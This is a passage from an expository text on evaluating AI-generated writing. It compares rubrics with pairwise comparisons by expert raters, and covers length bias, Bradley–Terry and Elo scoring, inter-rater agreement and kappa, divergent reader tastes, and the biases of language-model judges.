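Yang and colleagues also compared the points that outputs from different levels received on the same criterion, and about three-quarters of these comparisons were ties. Total scores varied widely, so the ties didn't arise because every output met every criterion. Some ties are unavoidable with yes-or-no criteria. If every output had an even chance of meeting a criterion, two outputs would still tie half the time.

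The wording of the criteria probably explains many of the other ties. Yang said in his talk that the rubric for one task, finding the important facts in a deposition, awards points for mentioning particular phrases from the transcript. For each task, Claude worked from the same ten document extracts at all three quality settings. If a phrase was prominent in those extracts, all three outputs would probably mention it, and if it was missing, none of them could. Such a criterion also gives no extra credit for explaining why the phrase matters.

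"Excellent" outputs received more points than "intermediate" ones in 14.1 per cent of criterion-level comparisons, fewer in 10.5 per cent, and the same number in the rest. A total score added up from such criteria therefore contains a lot of noise and very little information about which output was meant to rank higher.

Deductions can also keep better answers from scoring higher. When the researchers had the language model GPT-5.4 apply the rubrics, the average points earned rose from 9.4 for "intermediate" answers to 10.3 for "excellent" ones, but average deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the net score fell slightly. A longer answer has more room for mistakes, and deducting points for each one can cancel out the points gained by covering more. For the lawyers, though, removing the deductions made little difference.

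### How much of it was length?

The "excellent" outputs were typically twice as long as the "intermediate" ones. In 99.3 per cent of the comparisons, the output from the higher level was longer, so a lawyer could have recovered the intended order almost perfectly just by picking the longer text every time.

When a listener asked in June whether the prompts might have biased the results, Yang agreed that this was a concern and said that controlling for surface features was future work. The revised paper includes a test of one such feature, length. The researchers kept the "excellent" output from each pair and generated a new version of the weaker one, which was now longer than the "excellent" output by as much as it had previously been shorter. If the "excellent" memo had 1,500 words and the "intermediate" one 900, the new "intermediate" memo would have about 2,100. Twelve of the original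 lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs.

They had chosen the "excellent" output in 70.3 per cent of the original pairs. Now they chose it in 43.7 per cent, so they usually preferred the text that was meant to be worse.

To estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length, the researchers assumed that being longer had raised the preference for the "excellent" output by L percentage points and that being shorter now lowered it by the same amount. If all other differences between the outputs together add Q points in both cases, then 70.3 = 50 + Q + L and 43.7 = 50 + Q − L. Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about 66 per cent of the 20.3-point advantage above chance was associated with length. The estimate is rough because there were so few lawyers, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 44 to 94 per cent.

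This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased towards long documents. A longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one misses, and the new "intermediate" outputs may have improved when the model had more room. But two other results make it look likely that the lawyers used length as a shortcut. One is that the size of the gap in length hardly mattered. The higher level won 64.0 per cent of comparisons in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7 per cent in the quarter with the largest. If the lawyers had been rewarding extra analysis, an extra thousand words should have helped more than an extra hundred.

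The lawyers also worked quickly. In half of the pairs, one output was longer by about 600 words or more, and reading the extra words alone takes over two minutes at 250 words a minute. The median lawyer finished the whole comparison in less time than that. Each output appeared in two of a task's three comparisons, so the lawyers could go faster once they had seen it, but they must often have skimmed.

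The length test greatly weakens the case that comparisons measure quality better. If only a third of the advantage remained across the whole experiment, the win rate for comparisons would be about 56 per cent, against 54 per cent for rubrics. That calculation is unfair to comparisons, because nobody has run the same test on the rubric scores, which may also benefit from length. Still, the large gap in the headline figures is not a good reason to abandon rubrics.

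Each comparison was quicker than each score, but the total time saved depends on the number of outputs. Three outputs need three scores or three comparisons. Six outputs need six scores, but comparing every pair takes 15 comparisons, and at the median times the two methods take equally long. Organisers with many models can save time by comparing only some of the pairs and applying the Bradley–Terry model to the results.

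### Made-to-order quality and borrowed rubrics

The intended order also came from a prompt that changed all six qualities together. But in practice, lawyers have to choose between a brief with deep analysis and careless citations and one that is accurate but shallow. The researchers tested such mixed profiles with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and comparisons kept about the same lead over rubrics, but no lawyers took part in that test.

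Telling a model to write an "excellent" memo doesn't guarantee a better one. GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" outputs to "good" ones in 69 of 100 trials. The researchers chose a method that produced close calls because obvious differences would have made the comparisons too easy. But if some of the "excellent" memos were merely longer, a rubric was right to give them no extra points, and the experiment counted that as a failure. The experiment shows that comparisons recover what the prompt asked for, which is weaker than showing that they recover quality.

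The researchers also used existing rubrics, which lawyers working for Harvey had written in 2024. A different group of lawyers applied them. The rubrics range from 2 criteria to 26, and the shortest can hardly distinguish three competent answers. Half of the transactional rubrics have seven criteria or fewer, while every litigation rubric has at least eight. This may partly explain why rubric scores followed the intended order better in litigation, with a rank correlation of 0.429 against −0.094 for transactional work. When someone in the audience asked whether the rubrics were just not good enough, Yang called it a fair question and said a full answer would need a comparison with the best possible rubrics. The result therefore applies to Harvey's rubrics, and better ones might close much of the gap.

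The advantage of comparisons over rubrics also varied with the lawyers' experience. Among those with four to seven years in practice, comparisons favoured the higher level 74.3 per cent of the time and rubrics 55.5 per cent. Among those with twenty years or more, the figures were 55.7 and 50.6 per cent, the smallest advantage of any group. Yang had suggested in June that this pattern arose because the rank correlation depends on sample size, but these figures are win rates, which don't have that problem. However, only seven lawyers had twenty years or more in practice, and the advantage doesn't shrink steadily with experience, since it was 17 points for those with 12 to 15 years.

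The most experienced lawyers didn't benefit most from comparisons, as they should have if comparisons succeed mainly by drawing on tacit knowledge that a rubric leaves out, which is a popular explanation. They may have been less careful than their juniors, or less impressed by long memos. If they were less impressed by long memos, their disagreement with the intended order would count against that order. The experiment doesn't show which possibility is right, but a law firm that trusts its senior partners' judgement has reason to be uneasy about a measure of quality that the most experienced lawyers barely endorsed.

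### Fourteen tests for a short story

*Art or Artifice?* provides a checklist for judging fiction, the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. Its name and four headings (fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration) come from psychological tests that Ellis Paul Torrance published in the 1960s. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked eight writers and teachers of writing what they look for under each heading, then condensed their 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no tests. A rater has to justify each answer in a few sentences, and the story's score is the number of tests it passes.

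Ten other experts then used the tests on 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. The researchers made the models expand their stories until each was within 200 words of the human one, so the experts couldn't simply favour the longer text. Three experts judged every story. The following are five of the 14 tests, with the share of verdicts that were a pass:

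| Test | *New Yorker* | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parts form a unified whole | 91.7% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 0.27 |
| The ending feels earned | 91.7% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 0.48 |
| The story avoids clichés | 91.7% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 0.40 |
| The form is original | 63.9% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.41 |
| There is meaning below the surface | 88.9% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 0.66 |

The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across all 14 tests, the published stories passed 84.7 per cent, Claude's 30.0, GPT-4's 27.9 and GPT-3.5's 8.7. The published stories passed about three to ten times as many tests as the models' stories.

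Those scores are for models from 2023 and don't describe how well current models write. The choice of human writers may also have widened the gap. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) points out that their stories were all highly literary. The writers included Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

The experiment is still useful for understanding rubrics, because its rubric clearly separated the stories. After answering all the questions, the experts ranked the four stories that shared a plot and put the *New Yorker* story first 89 per cent of the time. The ranking wasn't independent of the rubric, since each expert had just given 56 yes-or-no answers about those stories. But the gap in quality was so wide that any sensible method would probably have found it. In JudgmentBench, one model wrote all three levels, and the differences were much finer. A criterion such as "the ending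 feels earned" may separate a published story from a clumsy one but be useless for choosing between two competent drafts about the library book.

The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests (average kappa 0.41), but their total scores for a story correlated at 0.69. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore recommend that one expert give all 14 tests as a set. Adding up the answers smooths out disagreements about particular faults, but the halo effect could produce the same pattern. An expert who dislikes a story may fail it on every test, in which case the total measures little more than dislike. The researchers didn't examine how much the tests overlap, so a score of 11 out of 14 may contain far fewer than 14 separate pieces of information.

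The tests also reflect the taste of the people who wrote them. One gives a point for several perspectives and another for original form, so a plainly told library story with a single narrator could lose two points however good it was. Only one of the eight experts suggested the test about endings. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge a leaning towards Western "highbrow" fiction. Experts with the same leaning would also bring it to pairwise comparisons, where it would be harder to see. A romance publisher can read the 14 tests and cross out the ones that don't suit romance.

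Researchers still use parts of the test. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of creativity tests for language models, includes five of its 14 measures. Because a model would do the judging, the researchers excluded measures on which people agreed too little (a kappa below 0.4) or the model judge didn't match people well enough. They left out the measure of meaning below the surface, although the experts agreed on it more than on almost any other. Choosing criteria because a model can apply them may leave out things that good readers notice.

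*Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also replaced the yes-or-no tests with comparisons. A model judge reads a new story beside the *New Yorker* one and decides how much better or worse the new story is on each of the 14 tests. With Claude 3.5 as the judge, this raised the share of story pairs it ranked in the same order as the experts from 64 to 75 per cent. The researchers chose the pass mark that gave the best match, apparently on the same small set of stories, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. Comparisons are promising for human raters too, because "is this ending better than that one?" is easier to answer than "is this ending good?" and still shows where a story is weak.

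### Choosing a method

Comparisons are better than rubrics for ranking. A company deciding which of three AI systems should write its market-entry memos can show its strategists unlabelled pairs and ask which memo they would rather take to the board. It should give all three systems the same page limit and check how often the longer memo won before choosing a system. Including a few pairs in which the weaker system's memo is longer would show how much the result depends on length. If two systems are close, asking more strategists will help more than asking the same one again.

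Rubrics suit organisers who need to know what is wrong with a memo or have to justify a verdict to someone else. A developer can do little with the knowledge that its model lost 60 per cent of comparisons, but it can act on the finding that four in five memos omitted the option of staying out of the market. Developers also use rubric scores as a reward in training, so badly chosen criteria do more harm there.

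Before using a rubric on a large scale, it's worth having two or three experts try it on memos whose order they already agree on. If the good and bad memos tie on a criterion, it won't help to rank them, though it may still belong in the rubric as a minimum requirement. Often the wording can be made more demanding. Memos will tie nearly every time on "discusses competitors", but probably not on "explains what happens to the forecast if the largest rival cuts its prices". Capping the total deduction for small errors prevents long memos from losing points simply because they contain more sentences.

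Written reasons are worth collecting with either method. In the fiction experiment, assessing a story took an expert about half an hour and cost $20, and much of the value was in the explanations. One literary agent complained that the models didn't know how to end a story, so they kept widening its scope until the characters were lost in talk of their legacy. A developer can learn more from that complaint than from a 19 per cent pass rate for endings. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) later used experts' explanations to model how individual judges assess creativity. An expert can also show what is wrong by rewriting the passage, which takes longer but leaves less to interpret.

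Raters can find respectable grounds for a choice they made at a glance, so the reason they give may not be what swayed them. Asking for a particular passage helps, because a rater who has only skimmed will struggle to name one. JudgmentBench made comments optional. If it had required the lawyers to justify each choice, the researchers could have checked whether those who picked the longer memo pointed to something useful in the extra pages or only called it "more thorough".

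## Turning judgements into scores and reading disagreement

A company has three market-entry memos, A, B and C, and wants to know how they compare. Thirty strategists judge each pair, without ties, and produce these invented results:

| Pair | Wins for the first memo | Wins for the second memo |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 21 | 9 |
| B against C | 21 | 9 |
| A against C | 23 | 7 |

Anyone can see that A is ahead and C is last. Scores add an estimate of how far apart the memos are.

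The usual formula for calculating them is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each memo one score. If A's score is a and B's is b, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. AI developers use the same formula to train reward models.

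### Fitting the scores by hand

The arithmetic is easier with strengths than with scores. A memo's strength is exp(score), and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The best-fitting strengths make the observed results most probable. With those strengths, each memo's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which is 44 for A, 30 for B and 16 for C.

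A beat B by 21 to 9, which suggests that A is 2.33 times as strong as B. If B is also 2.33 times as strong as C, then A is 5.44 times as strong as C and should win about 25 of their 30 comparisons. A won only 23, so these first estimates spread the memos too far apart.

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 are closer together. A should then beat B in four-sixths of their comparisons and C in four-fifths, which makes 20 + 24 = 44 wins. B's predicted total is 10 + 20 = 30 and C's is 10 + 6 = 16. All three predictions match the actual totals, so these strengths fit the data. The scores are the natural logarithms of the strengths: 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. A computer does the same search when there are hundreds of models.

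Leaderboards often convert these scores to the Elo scale used in chess. Multiplying each score by 174 and adding 1,000 puts C at 1,000, B at 1,120 and A at 1,241. A lead of 120 points means odds of two to one. A lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64 per cent, which is how often the editors preferred model B's stories in the first example. The starting point of 1,000 is arbitrary, so a rating on one leaderboard can't be compared with a rating on another.

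The scores are also less certain than their four digits make them look. With these 90 judgements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for A's lead over B runs from about 10 to 230 Elo points. A 10-point lead means A wins 51.4 per cent of comparisons, and distinguishing that from 50 per cent would take more than 4,000 direct comparisons.

### When one score per memo isn't enough

The model assumes that the memos can be placed in a single order. But the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that a group's preferences can be circular. Suppose one director ranks the memos A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three memos the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although every pair has a two-to-one majority.

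*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that one person can also have circular preferences when different qualities decide different comparisons. A strategist comparing three strategy documents might prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its evidence, and C to A because only C includes the option of staying out of the market.

The model also treats all raters alike, so a careless strategist's verdict counts as much as a careful one's.

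### What more raters can fix

An individual verdict is often wrong. In the JudgmentBench experiment, lawyers comparing two outputs favoured the one that was meant to be better 66.9 per cent of the time. If three lawyers judge the same pair, each with that chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 74 per cent of the time. With nine lawyers, the majority will be right about 86 per cent of the time.

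When Yang and colleagues pooled about 17 verdicts on each pair of quality levels, the resulting scores put the levels in the intended order in 91 per cent of cases, close to the 93 per cent that the calculation predicts. But the lawyers mostly read different versions of the outputs, so a lucky opening sentence in one version could influence only the few who saw it. If a firm asks nine partners about the same two briefs, they will all see the same opening sentences and are more likely to make the same mistakes.

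Pooling also helps less when some pairs are much harder than others. Suppose a third of the pairs are so clear that every lawyer gets them right, and the rest are so close that everyone guesses. One lawyer will then be right two-thirds of the time, and so will a majority of nine, because on the close pairs nine guesses are no better than one.

An error that all the raters share is worse, because adding raters increases confidence in the wrong answer. When the researchers made the weaker output longer, the lawyers chose the better output only 43.7 per cent of the time. ("Weaker" and "better" refer to the quality that the experiment's prompts intended.) If every lawyer has a 43.7 per cent chance of being right on a pair, a majority of nine is right 35 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 10 per cent.

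Evaluators can sometimes estimate a bias that raters share and subtract it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that raters may favour items from a particular group. The same approach would work for length, with the formula adding a bonus for the longer text to the score gap and estimating that bonus from the verdicts. But this requires enough pairs in which the longer text is the weaker one. The lawyers' original comparisons included almost none, so no formula could have separated the effect of length from the effect of quality.

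### What 71 per cent agreement means

Without an answer key, researchers can't count errors directly, so they usually report how often raters agree. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts agreed 71 per cent of the time and that an automated grader agreed with an expert 66 per cent of the time, which makes the grader look almost as good as an expert.

A simple model gives a less flattering picture. Suppose each comparison has an underlying verdict, the one that most of a very large panel of experts would give. Each expert matches it with the same probability, p, and the experts' errors are independent. Two experts agree if both match the underlying verdict or both miss it, so

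p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

which gives p = 0.82. If the grader matches the underlying verdict with probability g, then

0.82g + 0.18(1 − g) = 0.66

and g is about 0.75. The gap of 5 points in agreement has become one of nearly 8 points in accuracy. The expert is wrong about 18 per cent of the time and the grader about 25 per cent, so the grader makes roughly 1.4 times as many mistakes. Comparing the grader with individual experts hides part of the difference because the experts make mistakes too.

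For the same reason, even a perfect grader would agree with an individual expert only 82 per cent of the time. But a grader that was right more often than the experts would agree with each of them more than 71 per cent of the time, the rate at which they agree with one another.

Something similar has happened with images. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a model judge scored 168 images. The judge's scores correlated at 0.70 with the average of the four people's scores, while each person's scores correlated at 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three. The judge had a small advantage because an average of four is slightly more reliable than an average of three, but it agreed with the people at least about as well as another person would have.

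*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) warns that researchers have often mistaken agreement with human raters for accuracy. The calculation for GDPval infers accuracy from agreement by making strong assumptions, which the real data violate in several ways.

The first problem is how ties are scored. GDPval counts a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a win for the human professional as 0, and defines agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' verdicts. If one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, they get half a point for agreement. Two graders who chose among the three verdicts at random would score 56 per cent, so agreement of 71 per cent is less impressive than it would be if graders always had to pick a winner.

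Some comparisons are also much easier than others. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Suppose 42 per cent of the comparisons were obvious to every expert and the experts guessed on the rest. They would still agree with each other 71 per cent of the time, but each would be right only 71 per cent of the time, and the grader would be right 66 per cent of the time. If the experts' errors are independent and they do no worse than guessing on any comparison, their accuracy lies between 71 and 82 per cent, and the grader is between about 5 and 8 points less accurate.

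Shared errors could make the true accuracy even lower. If experts and the grader all favour a polished layout over correct figures, they will agree with one another more often than they are right.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Two raters can agree often without having noticed the same things. Suppose two editors screen stories for a magazine and each rejects 90 per cent. If they rejected stories at random, they would both reject 81 per cent and both accept 1 per cent, and so agree on 82 per cent. Agreement of 85 per cent would be only slightly better than chance.

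Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It takes the amount by which agreement exceeds chance and divides it by the largest possible excess. For the two editors, that is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. If each editor had accepted half the stories, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent, and the same 85 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. The fiction experts' 14 tests used Fleiss' kappa, which extends the method to more than two raters.

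When raters compare two unlabelled texts in random order, chance agreement is close to 50 per cent and correcting for it is simple. GDPval's 71 per cent agreement would become a kappa of 0.42 if there were no ties and the professionals and models won equally often. Chance agreement is much higher when a model nearly always loses, which may partly explain why graders agreed more about weak models.

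Patwardhan and colleagues didn't report kappa because they considered it less suited to ordered verdicts such as win, tie and loss. But some versions of kappa count a win versus a tie as a smaller disagreement than a win versus a loss, and reporting one would have made GDPval easier to compare with other tests.

Even corrected agreement figures can mislead if the raters didn't judge the same things. Yang and colleagues report agreement of 0.442 for rubrics, from lawyers who scored the same text, and 0.133 for comparisons, mostly from lawyers who read different texts. The gap therefore may not mean that rubrics are far more consistent, and the researchers warn against comparing the two figures.

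### Carelessness, close calls and taste

Two editors may disagree because one of them was careless, because the stories are about equally good, or because they want different things from a story. The agreement figure is the same in each case, but the organisers should respond differently. They can retrain or dismiss a careless editor, and record a tie when the stories are about equally good. When the editors want different things, neither is wrong, and the organisers have to decide whose taste matters.

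One way to find out why the editors disagree is to show them some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, with the order of the two stories reversed. Careless editors will contradict their earlier verdicts even on obvious pairs, while careful editors will do so mostly on close ones. Editors with different tastes will repeat their earlier choices and keep disagreeing with one another.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two existing collections, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot replies. Raters disagreed about which reply was better on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Chance-corrected agreement was low, at 0.27 and 0.39 respectively.

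The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and noted what might have divided the raters. A pair could have several causes.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift. One reply was 356 words long and the other 53, and people can reasonably disagree about which is more useful. The researchers concluded that most disagreements came from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes.

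That conclusion is probably too strong. The researchers could see how the replies differed but not why a rater had chosen one. Nearly every pair of chatbot replies differs in length or layout, so a reader who looks for such a difference will usually find one, even if the rater clicked at random. The researchers also had no category for raters who hadn't read the replies. The nearest was "errors", which covers mistakes in a reply that some raters may have missed.

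The study shows that much disagreement has a plausible explanation other than carelessness, and that organisers could prevent some of it. About a fifth of the disputed pairs involved an unclear request. If it's unclear from a request for a market-entry memo whether the reader wants a recommendation or a survey of options, rewriting the request will help more than hiring a third strategist to judge the memos.

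### Modelling readers one at a time

Length and layout are fairly easy to identify, but taste in fiction is harder. *The Reader is the Metric* tries to measure it separately for each reader. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno combined five earlier experiments, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They described each story by 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how much the mood changes. For each reader, they trained a program to use the differences in those features between two stories to predict which one the reader would prefer. They recorded which features the program relied on most.

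When the researchers sorted the readers by these features, without using any information about who the readers were, they found two groups. One was mostly lay readers, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and how easy the story was to read. The other was mostly critics and other experts, whose choices depended more on the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and changes in mood. Creative-writing students were split between the groups.

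The share of comparisons in which readers preferred the AI's text varied enormously between experiments:

| Texts | Readers | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Short film synopses by ordinary writers and a small model | Business students | 57.6% |
| Comic stories by people and 12 models | Creative-writing students | 23.0% |
| Longer film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron and GPT-4 | Literary experts | 13.1% |
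| *New Yorker* stories and stories by three models | Literary experts | 2.2% |

Marco and colleagues suggest that differences between readers explain much of the conflict between published results. Their individual models support the idea that readers weigh different things, but the writers, AI models and text lengths also differed between experiments. The 23 per cent in the second row is an average over 12 AI models. Several of them were poor, but GPT-4 scored higher than the human writers on most criteria.

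The two groups of readers also mostly come from different experiments. A program trained on 80-word synopses may rely on sentence structure because such short texts leave little room for themes to develop. The story experiment with three given words is better evidence that experts and lay readers differ, because both groups read stories from the same set. *The Reader is the Metric* also gives organisers a practical way to look for different tastes without deciding in advance who counts as an expert.

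### Two camps on one scale

If readers do fall into camps, averaging their verdicts can produce a score that describes none of them. Suppose half of a magazine's readers like spare prose and half like ornate prose, and the library story has spare, middling and ornate versions. The first camp's Bradley–Terry scores are 3 for the spare version, 2 for the middling one and 0 for the ornate one. The second camp's scores, in the same order, are 0, 2 and 3.

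| Comparison | First camp | Second camp | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare beats ornate | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Middling beats spare | 27% | 88% | 57% |
| Middling beats ornate | 88% | 27% | 57% |

Fitting one score per story to the combined results gives the spare and ornate versions equal scores, even though almost every reader strongly prefers one to the other. The middle version scores highest, by about 50 Elo points, although neither group of readers likes it best. A magazine that can print only one version may be happy with that compromise. But a chatbot can write a different story for each reader, and a developer that trains it on the combined score needlessly gives up that advantage.

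Hiring more readers measures their disagreement more precisely but doesn't resolve it. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) explains that as the number of raters grows, their average verdict converges on the share of the population that prefers each text. If 64 per cent of editors prefer a story, the share in a sample of nine editors will typically be off by 16 percentage points, and the share in a sample of a hundred by about 5.

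Anonymous comparisons, one from each reader, also can't show whether there are two camps. A result of 50 per cent could come from two camps with opposite tastes or from one crowd with no preference. Asking each reader to rank all three versions would help to tell these cases apart, because if there were two camps, readers who put the spare version first would usually put the ornate one last. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify such hidden groups, while rankings of three or more items can.

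*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that large collections of judgements are often anonymous or contain too few comparisons from each person. It proposes recording how long people take to choose, since a quick choice may indicate a strong preference. That could work for comparing two opening sentences, but a quick choice between two thirty-page briefs more likely means that the lawyer didn't read them.

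### Keeping the disagreement, or leaving it out

The simplest alternative to one averaged scale is a separate score for each group. A magazine could report that the spare version leads among one kind of reader and trails among the other. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) does something similar in a simulation with three groups, which prefer long, short and balanced continuations of a film review. Each group has its own Bradley–Terry scores, and the researchers can change the groups' sizes to see the effect of a different audience.

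Separate scores need more data, and some raters may have judged only a few texts. A common remedy is partial pooling, which combines a rater's own record with the average for everyone. An editor who has judged five stories gets an estimate close to the average, while one who has judged five hundred gets an estimate based mostly on their own verdicts. *PEBS* (2026) applies this to reward models, after finding that a single pooled model can be accurate overall and still predict individual raters less well. *PEBS* corrects for how each rater uses the scale, so it should handle harsh and lenient editors better than editors who want different kinds of story.

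Another option is to predict a range of scores for each text. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to estimate both a reply's average score and how much raters would differ about it. These models picked the preferred reply roughly two-thirds of the time, about as often as ordinary reward models did. Given one pair of replies that had sharply divided the raters and one that hadn't, the best model for each collection identified the divisive pair 62 to 65 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the ordinary models did slightly worse than that. The improvement is modest, but using such a model is cheaper than asking five people about every pair.

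Organisers can also leave disputed items out of training, as the public version of HelpSteer2 does with pairs on which the raters disagreed strongly. Usually they keep such items and record only the majority's choice, so a three-to-two split has the same effect on the reward model as a unanimous verdict. Leaving out disputed items probably removes more noise than information for factual questions, but for fiction it may remove the pairs most worth learning from. Editors will agree that a coherent story is better than one with its paragraphs shuffled, but half of them may find an ending brilliant and the other half find it pretentious. A model trained only on the agreed cases would learn to avoid obvious faults but not whether to risk an ending like that.

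## Using a language model as the judge

Having experts read every pair of texts is expensive, and it has to be done again for each new model. A language model can compare two thirty-page briefs in about a minute, so developers give it much of the work. Unlike reward models, most model judges haven't been trained on experts' choices, so their standards for judging a story come from their general training.

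### Setting up a judge

Suppose a company is testing how well four AI systems write market-entry memos. The judge should be able to write a decent memo itself, because a model that leaves out how rivals will respond is unlikely to notice when another memo does the same. It should also come from a different developer than the systems under test. If every leading developer has a system in the test, the company can use several judges and look at each one's verdicts separately.

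The prompt gives the judge the request, the source documents, the two memos and a description of what makes one better than the other. Asking for an analysis before the verdict helps, and so does including a sample of good work for comparison. Li and colleagues did both when they raised their judge's agreement with fiction experts to 75 per cent. They warn that if the sample is far better than every candidate, the judge may give them all the lowest mark and be unable to rank them.

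Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a judge's verdict. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) gave small model judges a short story and the same story with its words in random order. When asked which was "better", every judge reliably picked the real story. When asked which was "more creative", all the judges that had been through chatbot training failed the test, and one picked the scrambled version 87 per cent of the time. Anyone can run this check in an afternoon. Reading the prompt exactly as the judge receives it can also catch mistakes, such as the phrase "the more better response", which a slip in the researchers' code had produced.

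The company then runs the judge twice on each pair, swapping the order of the memos, because many judges favour one position regardless of content. Suppose that in 100 pairs the judge picks system A's memo both times in 48, B's both times in 27, and whichever memo comes first in the other 25. Counting those 25 as ties, worth half a win each, gives A a win rate of 60.5 per cent. If the company had used only one order, A would have won with 73 per cent if its memo always came first, but lost with 48 per cent if B's always did.

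None of this shows that the judge is right. To check that, the company needs experts' verdicts on a sample of the pairs, say 200. It can use half of them to improve the prompt, but it has to set the other half aside until the prompt is final. Otherwise it will choose a wording that happens to suit those particular memos, and the judge's measured agreement with the experts will be too high.

The judge's rate of agreement with experts means little without the rate at which experts agree with one another. In GDPval, experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time, and the automated grader agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. A hundred held-out pairs are too few to distinguish between those rates, because the margin of error is about nine points either way. The company should also report agreement separately for pairs from closely matched systems, because a judge can match the experts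 on most pairs by recognising the weakest system while still guessing between the top two.

The expert check stops being valid when the systems being evaluated change. If last year's memos varied widely in quality and this year's are all competent, last year's agreement figure will overstate how often the judge agrees with experts now. The judge can change too, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. The company should stick to one version of the judge and repeat the expert check if it has to switch.

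### Length and family likeness

Model judges, like the lawyers, tend to favor long documents. An evaluator can measure this bias by adding two paragraphs that restate a memo's earlier points, then asking the judge to compare the padded copy with the original. A judge that often prefers the padded copy is rewarding length, because nothing else has changed. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment, chatbot training made judges more sensitive to both length and order, so these tests are most important for the models that people are most likely to use as judges.

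Judges also favour their own writing and that of related models. One explanation, which Nik Khah and Bahreini take from earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues, is that a judge gives higher scores to any text it can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The text it predicts most easily comes from its own model family, so removing the models' names doesn't help.

Testing whether a judge favours its own model's writing requires at least two judges and some expert verdicts. Suppose experts prefer Claude's memo to Gemini's in 55 per cent of pairs, a Claude judge in 66 per cent and a GPT judge in 57 per cent. The Claude judge then overrates Claude by 11 points, while the GPT judge is close to the experts. Without the expert verdicts, an evaluator would know only that the two judges differ by nine points.

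### Too many metaphors

Ornament is harder to test for, because a good metaphor improves a story. Surge AI built Hemingway-bench, a ranking of how well models write, partly to show what automated graders get wrong. Professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other experienced writers made more than 5,000 blind comparisons of model outputs. The requests ranged from bedtime stories and emails to landlords to verse in the style of the Beat poets. The writers scored each output overall and on eight qualities, including coherence, humour and whether it met the user's unstated needs.

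One user asked for a story about leaving school for university in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. A model that ranked second at the time on EQ-Bench, a popular automated leaderboard for creative writing, wrote a story with four metaphors in the first five sentences. An expert called this "excessive to the point of parody" and preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash, but EQ-Bench's grader, which is based on Claude 3.7, chose the ornate one.

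The grader scored the plainer story higher on avoiding verbosity and "poetic overload", so it had detected the excess in the ornate one. But it scored the ornate story much higher on originality, coherence, character and writing quality, and those criteria outweighed the other two. A rubric can penalize overwriting and still favor an overwritten story if the same metaphors earn points under several other criteria.

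Surge AI claims that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". That would be worse than chance, but "as little as" suggests it was the lowest of several figures. If the figure came from only 100 pairs, random guessing would score that low about one time in ten. Surge AI also sells expert ratings, recruited the writers from its own platform and chose the examples. The claim is still plausible, because the metaphor example shows how a grader could systematically disagree with experts.

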